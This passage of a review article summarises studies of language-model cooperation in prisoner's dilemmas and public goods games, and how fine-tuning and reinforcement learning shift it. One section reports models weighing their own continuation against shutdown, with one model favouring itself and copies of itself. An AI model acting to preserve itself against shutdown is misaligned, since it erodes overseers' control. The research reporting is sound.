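Several models fall between these types. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate dropped from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent in the last round, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 30.4 per cent to zero. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, fell from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, so a model can learn to defect in the last round without reasoning training.

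Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for the Claude models, something they pursue even when it brings no later reward. The figures also fit a simpler rule. Opus 4.6 nearly always returned cooperation and rarely forgave defection, and it appears to have played the last round the same way. If 59 per cent of its opponents cooperated in the ninth round, its usual response rates would produce 57 per cent cooperation in the tenth. Affonso acknowledges that these models may simply not apply backward induction to cooperation.

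The types do not carry over perfectly to other experiments. De Melo and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners to the end. In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash still cooperated with some of these partners in the last round, depending on their reputation and facial expression, whereas its cooperation dropped sharply in the last round of Affonso's games. De Melo and colleagues presented the partners as people with faces, which may have made the last round seem less like an exercise.

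### Thinking on and off

The study includes two models tested with thinking on and off. Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without thinking and 39.3 per cent with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 28.5 and 26.5 per cent. With more than 500 trials per setting, an effect as large as most of those Li and Shirado found in one-shot games would have been obvious.

DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.0 per cent for V3. The difference came from forgiveness. R1 cooperated after 22.8 per cent of its opponents' defections and V3 after 8.8 per cent, although R1 returned cooperation slightly less often. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two models also went through different post-training.

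These comparisons probably understate the effect of reasoning. Models usually wrote some explanation in their visible answers even with thinking off, so the comparisons measure only the effect of additional reasoning. Repetition also matters, because even a selfish player can gain by cooperating over ten rounds.

Affonso's labels cannot be used to compare reasoning models with other models. The supplement lists the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models as non-thinking, but Pal and colleagues describe GPT-5 as reasoning by default, and de Melo and colleagues treat Gemini 3 Flash as a reasoning model. If the small GPT-5 models also reasoned, reasoning models were both at the bottom of the table and near the top.

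### Whether training methods explain the differences

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models cooperate because of constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles during training. The evidence is indirect and comes from the words that models used to explain their choices. Affonso scored how closely each model's wording resembled that of other models from the same developer, on a scale from −1 to 1. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's averaged −0.60, which means that OpenAI's models resembled other companies' models more than each other.

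Opus 4.6 used the phrase "mutual benefit" 3.2 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.1 for GPT-5 Nano. But a model that cooperates has more occasion to write about mutual benefit, so similar wording may only reflect similar choices. An explanation based on Constitutional AI would also have to account for why Haiku, another Anthropic model, cooperated much less, even after adjusting for its opponents. Anthropic's larger models do resemble each other, but the study did not vary any part of their training, and Affonso accepts that the data cannot identify the cause.

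### The same model in different studies

Some models look completely different from one study to the next:

| Model | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | 20-round prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game with sanctions | Affonso's ten games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 43–57% | – | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | – | 72% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 94% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 0% | 52.3% | – | 56.8% |
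| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 0% | – | – | 39.8% |

The one-shot figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash and V3 come from Li and Shirado, and those for Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku from Kundu and colleagues. The 20-round figures come from de Melo and colleagues. The public goods figures come from *Corrupted by Reasoning* and are average contributions as a share of the maximum.

Differences in setup explain the results for Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku. Kundu and colleagues told them to maximise their own points in a single round, whereas Affonso gave them ten rounds, in which cooperation could earn them more points.

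Gemini 2.0 Flash's behaviour is harder to explain because repetition seems to have had the opposite effect. Its opponents' behaviour cannot be the main reason, since the model cooperated in only 12.8 per cent of first rounds, before any opponent had acted. Position bias cannot explain the whole gap either, because a model that always picked the first option would cooperate 100 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's game and still about 50 per cent of the time with Affonso's shuffled options.

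The wording is a more plausible explanation. Li and Shirado let the model give points to a partner or keep them, which makes cooperation sound generous. Affonso described payoffs for two meaningless letters, as in "Option J". One study's prompt left future rounds uncertain, while the other's specified exactly ten. Li and Shirado also used a system prompt about taking part in a study, and Affonso used none. No experiment has changed these features one at a time for this model, so their separate effects are unknown.

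Llama 3.3 70B contributed almost everything when it played with six copies of itself and could receive rewards for doing so. In Affonso's games, it cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso presents this as a strategy that rewards opponents for defecting, but it may not be a strategy. Llama's cooperation rate had a standard deviation of only 9.9 points across trials, compared with 30 to 40 for most models. A player with a random 20 per cent chance of cooperating in each of ten rounds would have a standard deviation of about 12.6 points. Llama seems to have played much the same way regardless of the game or opponent, perhaps because of a habit tied to the letters or the round numbers.

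These disagreements are too large to be sampling error. With 100 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Gemini 2.0 Flash's one-shot cooperation rate is about 90 to 98 per cent, while Affonso's interval for the same model is 7.6 to 9.1 per cent. Each study measured cooperation precisely in its own set-up, but neither figure is the model's general cooperation rate.

Comparing models within one study doesn't fully solve this problem, because a change of set-up can affect each model differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more cooperative than DeepSeek-V3 in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma but far less cooperative in Affonso's games. The order of V3 and R1 also reversed between the two studies. A gap between a reasoning model and its counterpart under one prompt could therefore shrink or reverse under another. The results for Claude were more consistent, as thinking made little difference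 to 3.7 Sonnet's choices in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma or to Haiku's in Affonso's games.

Whether a model resembles people can also depend on which round is compared. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eight of 11 models contributed about as much as people in the first round of a public goods game, but none did in the last. People's contributions usually decline over such a game, but seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the start.

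### Models from later in 2026

Newer models differ from each other just as much. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the Chinese model GLM 5.3. Each model chose between packages of tasks that paid credits to itself and to another model. Both had to pay 10 credits per round for upkeep, and the prompt warned that an instance with a negative balance would be shut down. In the basic version, the other model would never learn about the choice, so it could not reward generosity.

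Fable acted as if a credit for almost any other model was worth as much as one for itself, so its *w*, the weight a player gives to others' points, would be about 1. It accepted its own shutdown to keep the other model running. The main exception was that Fable was more willing to let a model shut down if that model was described as spending its spare credits on video games.

Sol gave equal weight only to its own continuation, a copy of itself, or a model with similar goals. Sol and GLM gave more when the prompt said that future partners would see their choices, while Fable's choices hardly changed. A concern for reputation therefore seems to explain some of Sol's and GLM's generosity, but not Fable's.

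The goal in the prompt again affected the models' behaviour. In another version, Perrault and Wilder told the models that they were in a test and that success meant a high average number of credits over many runs. Sol and GLM became much less generous. Fable began to favour copies of itself, which makes sense if the aim is to raise the average for models that play as it does. All three reasoned before choosing, so reasoning did not lead them to the same behaviour.

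*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports average cooperation rates of 95.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 77.9 per cent for GLM-4.7 in a five-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Adding agents that persistently defected lowered these rates to 83.0 and 65.4 per cent. GPT-5.5's rate is almost twice that of GPT-5.4 in Affonso's study, but the opponents and the number of rounds also differed, so the comparison does not show that OpenAI's models have become more cooperative.

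Perrault and Wilder caution that current models' behaviour changes a great deal with the framing of the task and may not predict what they do elsewhere. In one comparison, they described the other model as a duplicate of Sol's entire context and changed only one word, calling it either a "continuation" or a "fork". Sol usually accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork.

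## What each stage of training does to cooperation

Comparing a model's checkpoints from successive training stages can show which stage changed its cooperation. If reinforcement learning changes a disposition that the model learned from human text, that disposition should appear in the base model and in every checkpoint before reinforcement learning, but not in the checkpoint after it.

Comparing checkpoints is still not a controlled experiment. A developer usually runs each stage once, in a fixed order and with its own choice of data, so a change during a stage may come from the data rather than the training method. None of the stages discussed here rewarded a model for its score in a game.

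### Seven model families at three stages

Liu and colleagues compared base, fine-tuned and further-trained checkpoints in seven families of small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The third stage was preference training, except in DeepSeekMath, where it was reinforcement learning on mathematical problems.

Copies of the same checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40. The prompts gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and set long-run points as the goal. In separate one-shot tests, the prompts described a single decision and mentioned no other rounds. Every checkpoint had to give a rationale before choosing.

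All players had the same two options in the public goods game, the volunteer's dilemma, the assurance game and two others. In the common-pool game, each of three players takes a little or a lot from a shared resource, and each unit earns less as the group takes more. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, a player can pay a cost to benefit each of the other two.

The trust game also had two options per player, but one player was an investor and the other two decided whether to return money. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each chose from eight or more claims, and the player with the lower claim received a bonus. The researchers varied the payoffs to make 84 versions of the seven games.

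With 40 rounds visible, both later checkpoints cooperated less than the base model, on average, in all six games with two options. Averaging the published rates over the tested payoffs gives these figures for the games other than the trust game:

| Game | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After further optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common pool | 65% | 31% | 23% |
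| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |
| Traveller's dilemma (claim, from 0 to 100) | 40 | 67 | 62 |

Most of the fall in cooperation came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training or reinforcement learning. But cooperation rose in the traveller's dilemma, where the cooperative choice is a high claim and post-training raised claims considerably.

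The later checkpoints also responded more to the return on cooperating. When the return per unit in the public goods game fell from 0.8 to 0.4, contributions fell from 60 to 57 per cent among base models, from 43 to 34 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and from 42 to 31 per cent at the third checkpoint. Greater sensitivity to payoffs may therefore explain some of the lower cooperation at these later checkpoints.

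In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, the researchers instead varied the benefit to the other players and kept the giver's loss fixed. If the others together gain *R* times what the giver loses, a player who values each of their points at *w* of its own should give, in a single round, when *w* is above 1/*R*. Raising *R* from 1.1 to 2.4 lowers that threshold from 0.91 to 0.42, but cooperation rose by only about 3 percentage points at each of the later checkpoints and not at all among base models. Few choices at any stage seem to have depended on how much the others would gain.

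### Sensitivity to a longer record

*The Memory Curse* had found that models often cooperate less when they can see more past rounds. Liu and colleagues measured this effect at each training stage by comparing cooperation rates with two and with 40 past rounds visible. Averaged over the six two-option games, the rate with 40 rounds was lower by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points at the third checkpoint.

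In all seven families, both later checkpoints cooperated less with the longer record. Their cooperation fell by more than the base model's in every family except InternLM2, where it fell by less than 3 points and the base model's fell by 7.6.

Post-training therefore added almost 10 points to the decline, about 7 of them by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The remaining 3 or so could be a chance difference between families. The 7 points are also uncertain, because with only seven families the published mean and standard deviation imply a 95 per cent interval from just above zero to about 14 points.

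The players in these games are copies of the same checkpoint, so changing the checkpoint also changes each player's partners. If one copy defects and the others retaliate, the record of defections makes all of them less likely to cooperate. To separate a model's own response from this effect, the researchers gave different checkpoints the same saved records of a public goods game and asked each for one decision. They then asked again without showing the records.

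When the prompt said the game would probably continue, seeing the records lowered contributions by 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 22 points at the third checkpoint. When the prompt said the round was the last, the reductions were 16 and 12 points. A selfish player would ignore the past in a last round, because contributing reduces its payoff by the same amount whatever happened before. The models seem to have been reciprocating, or following a habit that resembles reciprocity. The size of the effect varied widely between model families, especially in the last round.

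Telling models that another round was likely had mixed effects. In the common-pool game, models showed more restraint when told there was a 99 per cent chance of another round than when told the round was the last. The difference was 6 points for base models, 14 after supervised fine-tuning and 25 at the third checkpoint, as would be expected if training teaches models to consider later rounds. But the same instruction hardly changed average contributions in the public goods game, and it lowered claims in the traveller's dilemma, where the prospect of more rounds gives players more reason to keep claims high.

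A one-shot test can also mislead about the effect of a training stage. In one-shot public goods games, the third checkpoint contributed 8.6 points more than the fine-tuned one, but in repeated games with 40 rounds visible it contributed 0.8 points less. In the volunteer's dilemma, the difference fell from +2.7 points to −7.3, and it fell in all seven families.

### What a base model's choice means

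SmolLM2's base model cooperated in more than 99 per cent of decisions in all five games that give every player the same options. In the traveller's dilemma, however, its average claim was 4 on a scale from 0 to 100, close to the least cooperative choice. If the cooperative option and the lowest claim shared a position or label, a habit of picking it would produce both results, which generosity would not.

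The base versions of DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 behaved similarly, cooperating on average between 83 and 99 per cent of the time in each of the five games. Mistral's base model contributed to the public good about 48 per cent of the time at every return, roughly what tossing a coin would produce.

Separating the three families with nearly uniform base models from the other four changes the result considerably. Each cell gives the average rate at the base, fine-tuned and third checkpoints, with 40 rounds visible:

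| Game | SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath, Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3, InternLM2, Nemotron-Cascade, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 99% → 37% → 23% | 28% → 38% → 47% |
| Common pool | 91% → 35% → 21% | 45% → 27% → 25% |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 95% → 11% → 5% | 23% → 16% → 13% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 98% → 40% → 26% | 59% → 52% → 50% |
| Assurance | 99% → 86% → 82% | 77% → 69% → 75% |

In the four other families, post-training raised contributions to the public good. Much of that rise comes from Zephyr, the post-trained version of Mistral, which contributed 89 per cent of the time at its third checkpoint. Without Zephyr, the average still rises from 21 to 33 per cent. In most of the other games, cooperation fell in these four families, but by much less than in the three families whose base models nearly always cooperated. Those three families also account for much of the added sensitivity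 to history. Supervised fine-tuning increased the decline by about 10 points on average in those families and by about 5 in the rest. A model that always gives the same answer cannot respond to a longer record, so any training that makes its answers vary will appear to make it more sensitive.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) supports this caution. The researchers gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models tended to choose the answer labelled "A", especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the base models chose each option about equally often, whatever the question.

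Those models were older, and the researchers read their answers from next-token probabilities, with no written rationale. Their result shows that a stable percentage can come from the format of a question, but it does not show that every base model's choice in a game is arbitrary. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar preference for "A" in instruction-tuned models, so chat training did not remove the problem.

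Two of the base models in the cooperation study clearly distinguished between the games. Qwen3-8B, from which NVIDIA made Nemotron-Cascade, contributed to the public good about 15 per cent of the time and cooperated in about 1 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. In the assurance game, where joining is worthwhile if the others join, it joined almost every time. Olmo 3's base model behaved similarly, and its rate of volunteering fell from 83 to 30 per cent as the cost of volunteering rose from an eighth to seven-eighths of the benefit.

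The developers of these base models also added reasoning material to their text-prediction training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the second stage of Qwen3's text prediction covered about 5 trillion tokens, with a larger share of science, coding, reasoning and synthetic text than the first. Reasoning material, as well as ordinary human writing, may therefore have contributed to both models' low cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The choices of the uniform base models, by contrast, may not reflect any disposition that later training could change.

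### What supervised fine-tuning teaches

Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly to the early fall in cooperation, through the example answers used in fine-tuning. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its model's example answers came from DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and a later version of R1. The mathematics examples alone numbered 2.77 million in the first round of fine-tuning and 1.88 million in the second. For general requests, the team paired an answer from the newer R1 with one from V3, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, so that Nemotron-Cascade would learn to answer with and without reasoning.

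Olmo 3 has a less obvious link to reasoning models: its Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model. Ettinger and colleagues removed the reasoning traces from the examples they used to train Instruct, and replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. Several other models therefore influenced the checkpoint that represents ordinary fine-tuning in this family.

Imitation of reasoning models cannot explain the whole pattern. Zephyr, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath, SmolLM2 and the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 all came out in 2023 or 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. Yet SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 cooperated less after fine-tuning in all five games that give every player the same options, and they had the three largest average drops of the seven families.

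Supervised fine-tuning also has the largest effect on the opinions that models express. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models themselves, which let them vary the data while starting from the same model. They saved checkpoints and asked each one 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

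The choice of training examples had a large effect on Llama-3-3B's answers about immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the shift was nearly complete after 9 per cent of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised it by only 0.01 and made the model more supportive of immigration.

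Preference training on a standard dataset usually changed these opinions less than fine-tuning did. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, in which the preferred and rejected answers often expressed almost the same values. When they built pairs with a clear contrast in values, preference training could change a model's stance, and the result depended on the algorithm. The experiment measured stated opinions rather than choices in a game, but it suggests why fine-tuning might change cooperation more than preference training does, and that different data could reverse this order.

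### Seven checkpoints of Nemotron-Cascade

Nemotron-Cascade makes it possible to separate several kinds of reinforcement learning, because NVIDIA applied them one after another and released a checkpoint after each. Liu and colleagues tested all seven checkpoints in the five games with the same two options for every player:

| Checkpoint | What the stage trained or rewarded | One-shot | Two rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
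|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | predicting text | 55% | 54% | 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | imitating example answers | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| Preference training | answers that a model of human judgments rated highly | 56% | 58% | 39% |
| Instruction following | meeting explicit constraints | 67% | 64% | 53% |
| Mathematics | correct answers | 66% | 65% | 54% |
| Programming | code that passed tests | 61% | 61% | 53% |
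| Software repair | repairs that resembled a reference solution | 62% | 62% | 52% |

One-shot cooperation fell by 15 points during supervised fine-tuning, recovered during preference training and rose by another 11 points during training on instructions. The mathematics and programming stages, which are the most closely associated with reasoning models, together lowered it by about 6 points. The final model still cooperated more than the base model in one-shot games.

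The mathematics stage lowered one-shot cooperation by only about 1 point, which variation between runs could explain, and barely changed cooperation in the repeated games. The programming stage lowered cooperation more, but by much less than the preceding rise. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that rewarding correct answers generally reduces cooperation.

Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, the 8-billion-parameter model's one-shot cooperation rose from 40 to 62 per cent, while its mathematics also improved. Wang and colleagues report that it already solved 83.6 per cent of problems from the 2024 AIME after supervised fine-tuning, and 89.5 per cent at the end of training.

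Cooperation fell during fine-tuning only in the one-shot games. In repeated games, the fine-tuned model cooperated about as often as the base model. This may be because the model had learned from R1's answers to reason that a single round offers no later reward for cooperating. However, the repeated-game prompts also stated a long-run goal, so the two tests differed in more than the number of rounds.

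Instruction-following training gave the largest rise in cooperation after preference training, but it also made cooperation less sensitive to payoffs. With 40 rounds visible, the fall in cooperation across the tested payoffs shrank from 12.6 points to less than 1. The model may have learned to treat the cooperative option as the expected answer to the prompt, though the experiment did not test this. After the programming stage, the fall across payoffs was back at 12.6 points, while cooperation stayed at 53 per cent.

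Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect reinforcement learning to leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards someone else's answers, while reinforcement learning trains it on answers it has written itself, so existing behaviour tends to survive unless the new reward works against it. Their argument is about test scores in mathematics, coding and other domains, but it would also explain why rewarding correct sums barely changed cooperation here.

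These results come from one model that NVIDIA trained in one order. The mathematics stage came after instruction and preference training, and that earlier training may have made the model's cooperation more resistant to change. The final model also remained somewhat more sensitive to history than the base model. When the average includes the trust game, a longer record of past rounds reduced cooperation by 6.4 points in the base model and 10.4 in the final model, although both cooperated about 54 per cent of the time with 40 rounds visible.

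### DeepSeekMath

DeepSeekMath went directly from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, and its cooperation fell sharply. These are its average rates with 40 rounds visible:

| Game | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Common pool | 91% | 59% | 22% |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 96% | 9% | 4% |
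| Volunteer's dilemma | 97% | 41% | 14% |
| Assurance | 99% | 82% | 75% |

Of the seven families, this one provides the strongest evidence that outcome-based reinforcement learning can reduce cooperation. The change is too consistent to be sampling error. The final checkpoint still usually joined in the assurance game, so the change does not look like a simple switch to the other label.

Better calculation does not explain the fall in volunteering. A volunteer always receives the benefit *B* minus the cost, while a player who holds back receives *B* only if someone else volunteers. When the cost was an eighth of the benefit, volunteering earned 0.875*B*. The reinforcement-trained copies volunteered in only 16.5 per cent of decisions at that cost, so the chance that at least one of a player's two partners would volunteer was at most 33 per cent, and holding back earned at most 0.33*B* on average.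 In at least half of all rounds, nobody volunteered and everyone earned nothing.

A selfish player who understood the game and its partners would have volunteered much more often. The training may have taught the model to act as if others would volunteer, or to favour whichever option requires no sacrifice. Either would reduce cooperation without making the model better at increasing its own payoff.

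Repeated play may have made the change look larger than it was. All the players were copies of the same checkpoint, so each could respond to the others' refusals by refusing more often. Mathematical training was also not the only kind to produce a large fall at the third checkpoint, as preference training lowered Nemotron-Cascade's volunteering from 75 to 58 per cent under the same conditions.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered cooperation in DeepSeekMath but left it unchanged in Nemotron-Cascade. The two started from different base models, learned from different examples and went through different training before the mathematics stage. DeepSeekMath's base model nearly always cooperated, but this tendency had already disappeared after supervised fine-tuning, so the later fall is poor evidence that reinforcement learning removed something inherited from human text.

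### Whether post-training makes choices less like people's

A model can become less like people by cooperating more or by cooperating less. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, measured resemblance by testing how well models predict people's choices. They gave a model the record of a game that a person had played, up to one decision, and compared the probability it assigned to each option with what people had chosen.

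The study covered 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The main test used 10,050 human decisions from bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two repeated games, the prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky. The table counts the comparisons in which each version predicted people better:

| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
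|---|---|---|
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky | 81 | 13 |
| First round of bargaining | 32 | 61 |
| First round of negotiation | 33 | 39 |
| First round of persuasion | 23 | 30 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's choices far better than post-trained models after the first round of a repeated game, while post-trained models did better in first rounds and one-shot games. The base models kept a lead of about five to one in repeated games when both versions received identical prompts, so prompt format does not explain their advantage there.

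Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models from how people behave towards how people ought to behave. Raters may discourage behaviour such as retaliation, bluffing and grudges, which matter more as a game goes on. In one-shot games, people's choices are closer to textbook predictions, with a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium. Post-trained models' predictions were also closer to that equilibrium, with an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models.

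In a social dilemma, what a player "ought" to do can mean what raters approve of or what game theory prescribes. Raters may approve of cooperation, but the equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Post-trained models predicted people better in one-shot games of this type too, by 57 comparisons to 14. Learning more game theory would explain this result at least as well as learning what raters approve of.

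A model could learn to predict human defection accurately and still cooperate itself, much as GPT-4 predicted more selfishness from people than GPT-4o showed. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of behaviour in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments, including economic games, memory tests and word judgments. They measured the probability that each model assigned to these responses.

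Base models matched human behaviour more closely than instruction-tuned or reasoning models in almost every direct comparison. On average, the fit was 0.11 standard deviations worse for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 worse for reasoning models, so the reasoning models departed only slightly further from human behaviour. Both effects are small by the usual standards of psychology.

The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became better at predicting people. Post-trained models' less varied answers cannot fully explain their worse fit. Less variety would worsen the fit even if the models still ranked the options correctly, but they also picked people's actual choices less often.

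Both studies use the human data from the repeated games of Akata and colleagues and the same large collection of one-shot games, so their results on these games do not independently confirm each other. The other experiments in Psych-201 extend the finding well beyond games, but they show that the models resemble people less in general, not that the models' generosity changes.

Training after text prediction does not always make a model less like people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier version of the dataset. On tasks outside its training, it predicted people better than its starting model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

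## Training models directly on the payoffs of the games

In DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade, the mathematics stage could change cooperation only as a side effect. Several research groups have instead rewarded language models directly for the points they win in a social dilemma. A model that learns to defect this way is doing what it was rewarded for, so the result is not evidence that training on mathematics makes models selfish. These experiments show how easily reinforcement learning can replace cooperative behavior, which partners and rewards prevent this, and how far the new behavior spreads.

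### How a payoff becomes a habit

Training on a game's payoffs works like training on mathematical problems, except that the model is rewarded for its moves instead of its answers. The model samples its moves, so it sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. Training then makes a move more likely if it earned more than an average or expected reward. The difference between the move's reward and that average or expected reward is called the move's advantage.

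Suppose that two learners play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that each cooperates with probability *q*, and that the reward is the player's own points in that round. Cooperating earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns 4*q* + 1:

| Both players' cooperation rate | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Average points per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
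| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

At a cooperation rate of 90 per cent, cooperating has an advantage of −0.19 and defecting one of +1.71, so the update makes both players defect more. Defecting still earns more at the lower cooperation rate, so the next update reduces the rate again. Each player improves its response to the other's current play, but the payoff to each falls from almost 3 points per round to 1. This drift towards defection can start only if the model sometimes defects. If every sampled move is cooperative, all the moves earn the same and the update favours neither cooperating nor defecting.

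Cooperation can survive training if the reward for a move reflects how the partner responds in the next round. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating in two successive rounds earns 6 points. Defecting and then cooperating earns 5, because the partner copies the defection and the player earns nothing in the second round. Rewarding the first move with the points from both rounds favours cooperation, as long as a second-round point counts for more than two-thirds of a first-round point. If each move is rewarded only with the points from its own round, training favours defection regardless of how the partner responds.

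### Game points and moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In the prompt, they gave the model the payoff table and the previous round's moves, called the options "action1" and "action2", and told it to get the highest possible score and not to explain its choice. Training lasted 1,000 updates, each based on five moves against tit-for-tat or three against a second learning model. They repeated each condition five times.

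When rewarded for its own points, the model learned to defect nearly 100 per cent of the time against tit-for-tat and did much the same against the second learner. Over many rounds, constant defection against tit-for-tat earns fewer points than steady cooperation, since it brings 1 point per round after the first instead of 3.

The training software probably explains this. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports that Tennant and colleagues used TRL, a popular training library whose default version of their algorithm treats each move as a separate one-step problem. The reward for a defection would then never include the retaliation that followed, so the model would in effect have learned a one-shot game.

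Tennant and colleagues also tried three other rewards:

- **A penalty only:** the model lost 3 points for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and its game points did not count. It almost completely stopped doing so. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, although defecting against a defector cost nothing.
- **Both players' points:** cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the partner does, and the model learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat.
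- **Its own points minus the penalty:** the model cooperated in about half of its moves but avoided defecting against cooperators.

In principle, a much smaller change would have been enough. Defecting gains the model 1 point in the current round, so any penalty above 1 point outweighs that gain. If the reward is the model's own points plus *w* times its partner's, cooperating loses the model 1 point and gives its partner 3, so *w* only has to exceed one third. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *w* has to exceed two thirds. These thresholds are calculated from the payoffs, and the experiment did not test how reliably a model learns near them.

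Defection was also easy to reverse. In another test, the researchers rewarded the model's own points for 500 updates, then switched to a moral reward, based on either the penalty or both players' points, for another 500. By the end of training, the model cooperated less than one trained on the moral reward throughout, but the two played similarly in later tests. Against tit-for-tat, the second half of training involved only about 2,500 moves.

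### When the partner is learning too

Crediting a move with the payoffs from later rounds does not help cooperation if the partner fails to reciprocate. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained the same small Gemma model with a modified algorithm that took whole 20-round games into account. Two independent learners still ended up defecting against each other, earning 1.00 point each per round.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same with larger models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than the mutual defection payoff, but gradually fell to it as it trained against itself. Their algorithm also counted payoffs from later rounds. The models probably learned to defect anyway because a copy of the same model does not punish defection reliably enough at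 the start, so defecting earns more in later rounds too.

In each round of Trust-and-Split, their most complex game, two players divide ten coins that are worth 10 points each to one of them and 1 point each to the other. Each player has private information about who values the coins more. They exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. If they tell the truth and always give the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for everything, each averages 27.5. Models trained to maximize their own points were honest about their private information but then tried to take all the coins.

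To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which adds a term for the partner:

training signal = own advantage + *w* × partner's advantage

Here *w* is proportional to the sum of the player's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. If those rounds went better than expected, *w* is positive and training reinforces moves that help the partner; if they went worse, *w* is negative and it reinforces moves that hurt the partner. The finished model does not need access to its partner's rewards, because it has learned a strategy much like tit-for-tat.

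In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 2.96 points per round against itself with this method and 1.0 without the added term. In Trust-and-Split, the researchers paired models trained in three ways:

| First player trained on | Second player trained on | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' points | Both players' points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
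| Both players' points | Own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Both players' points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

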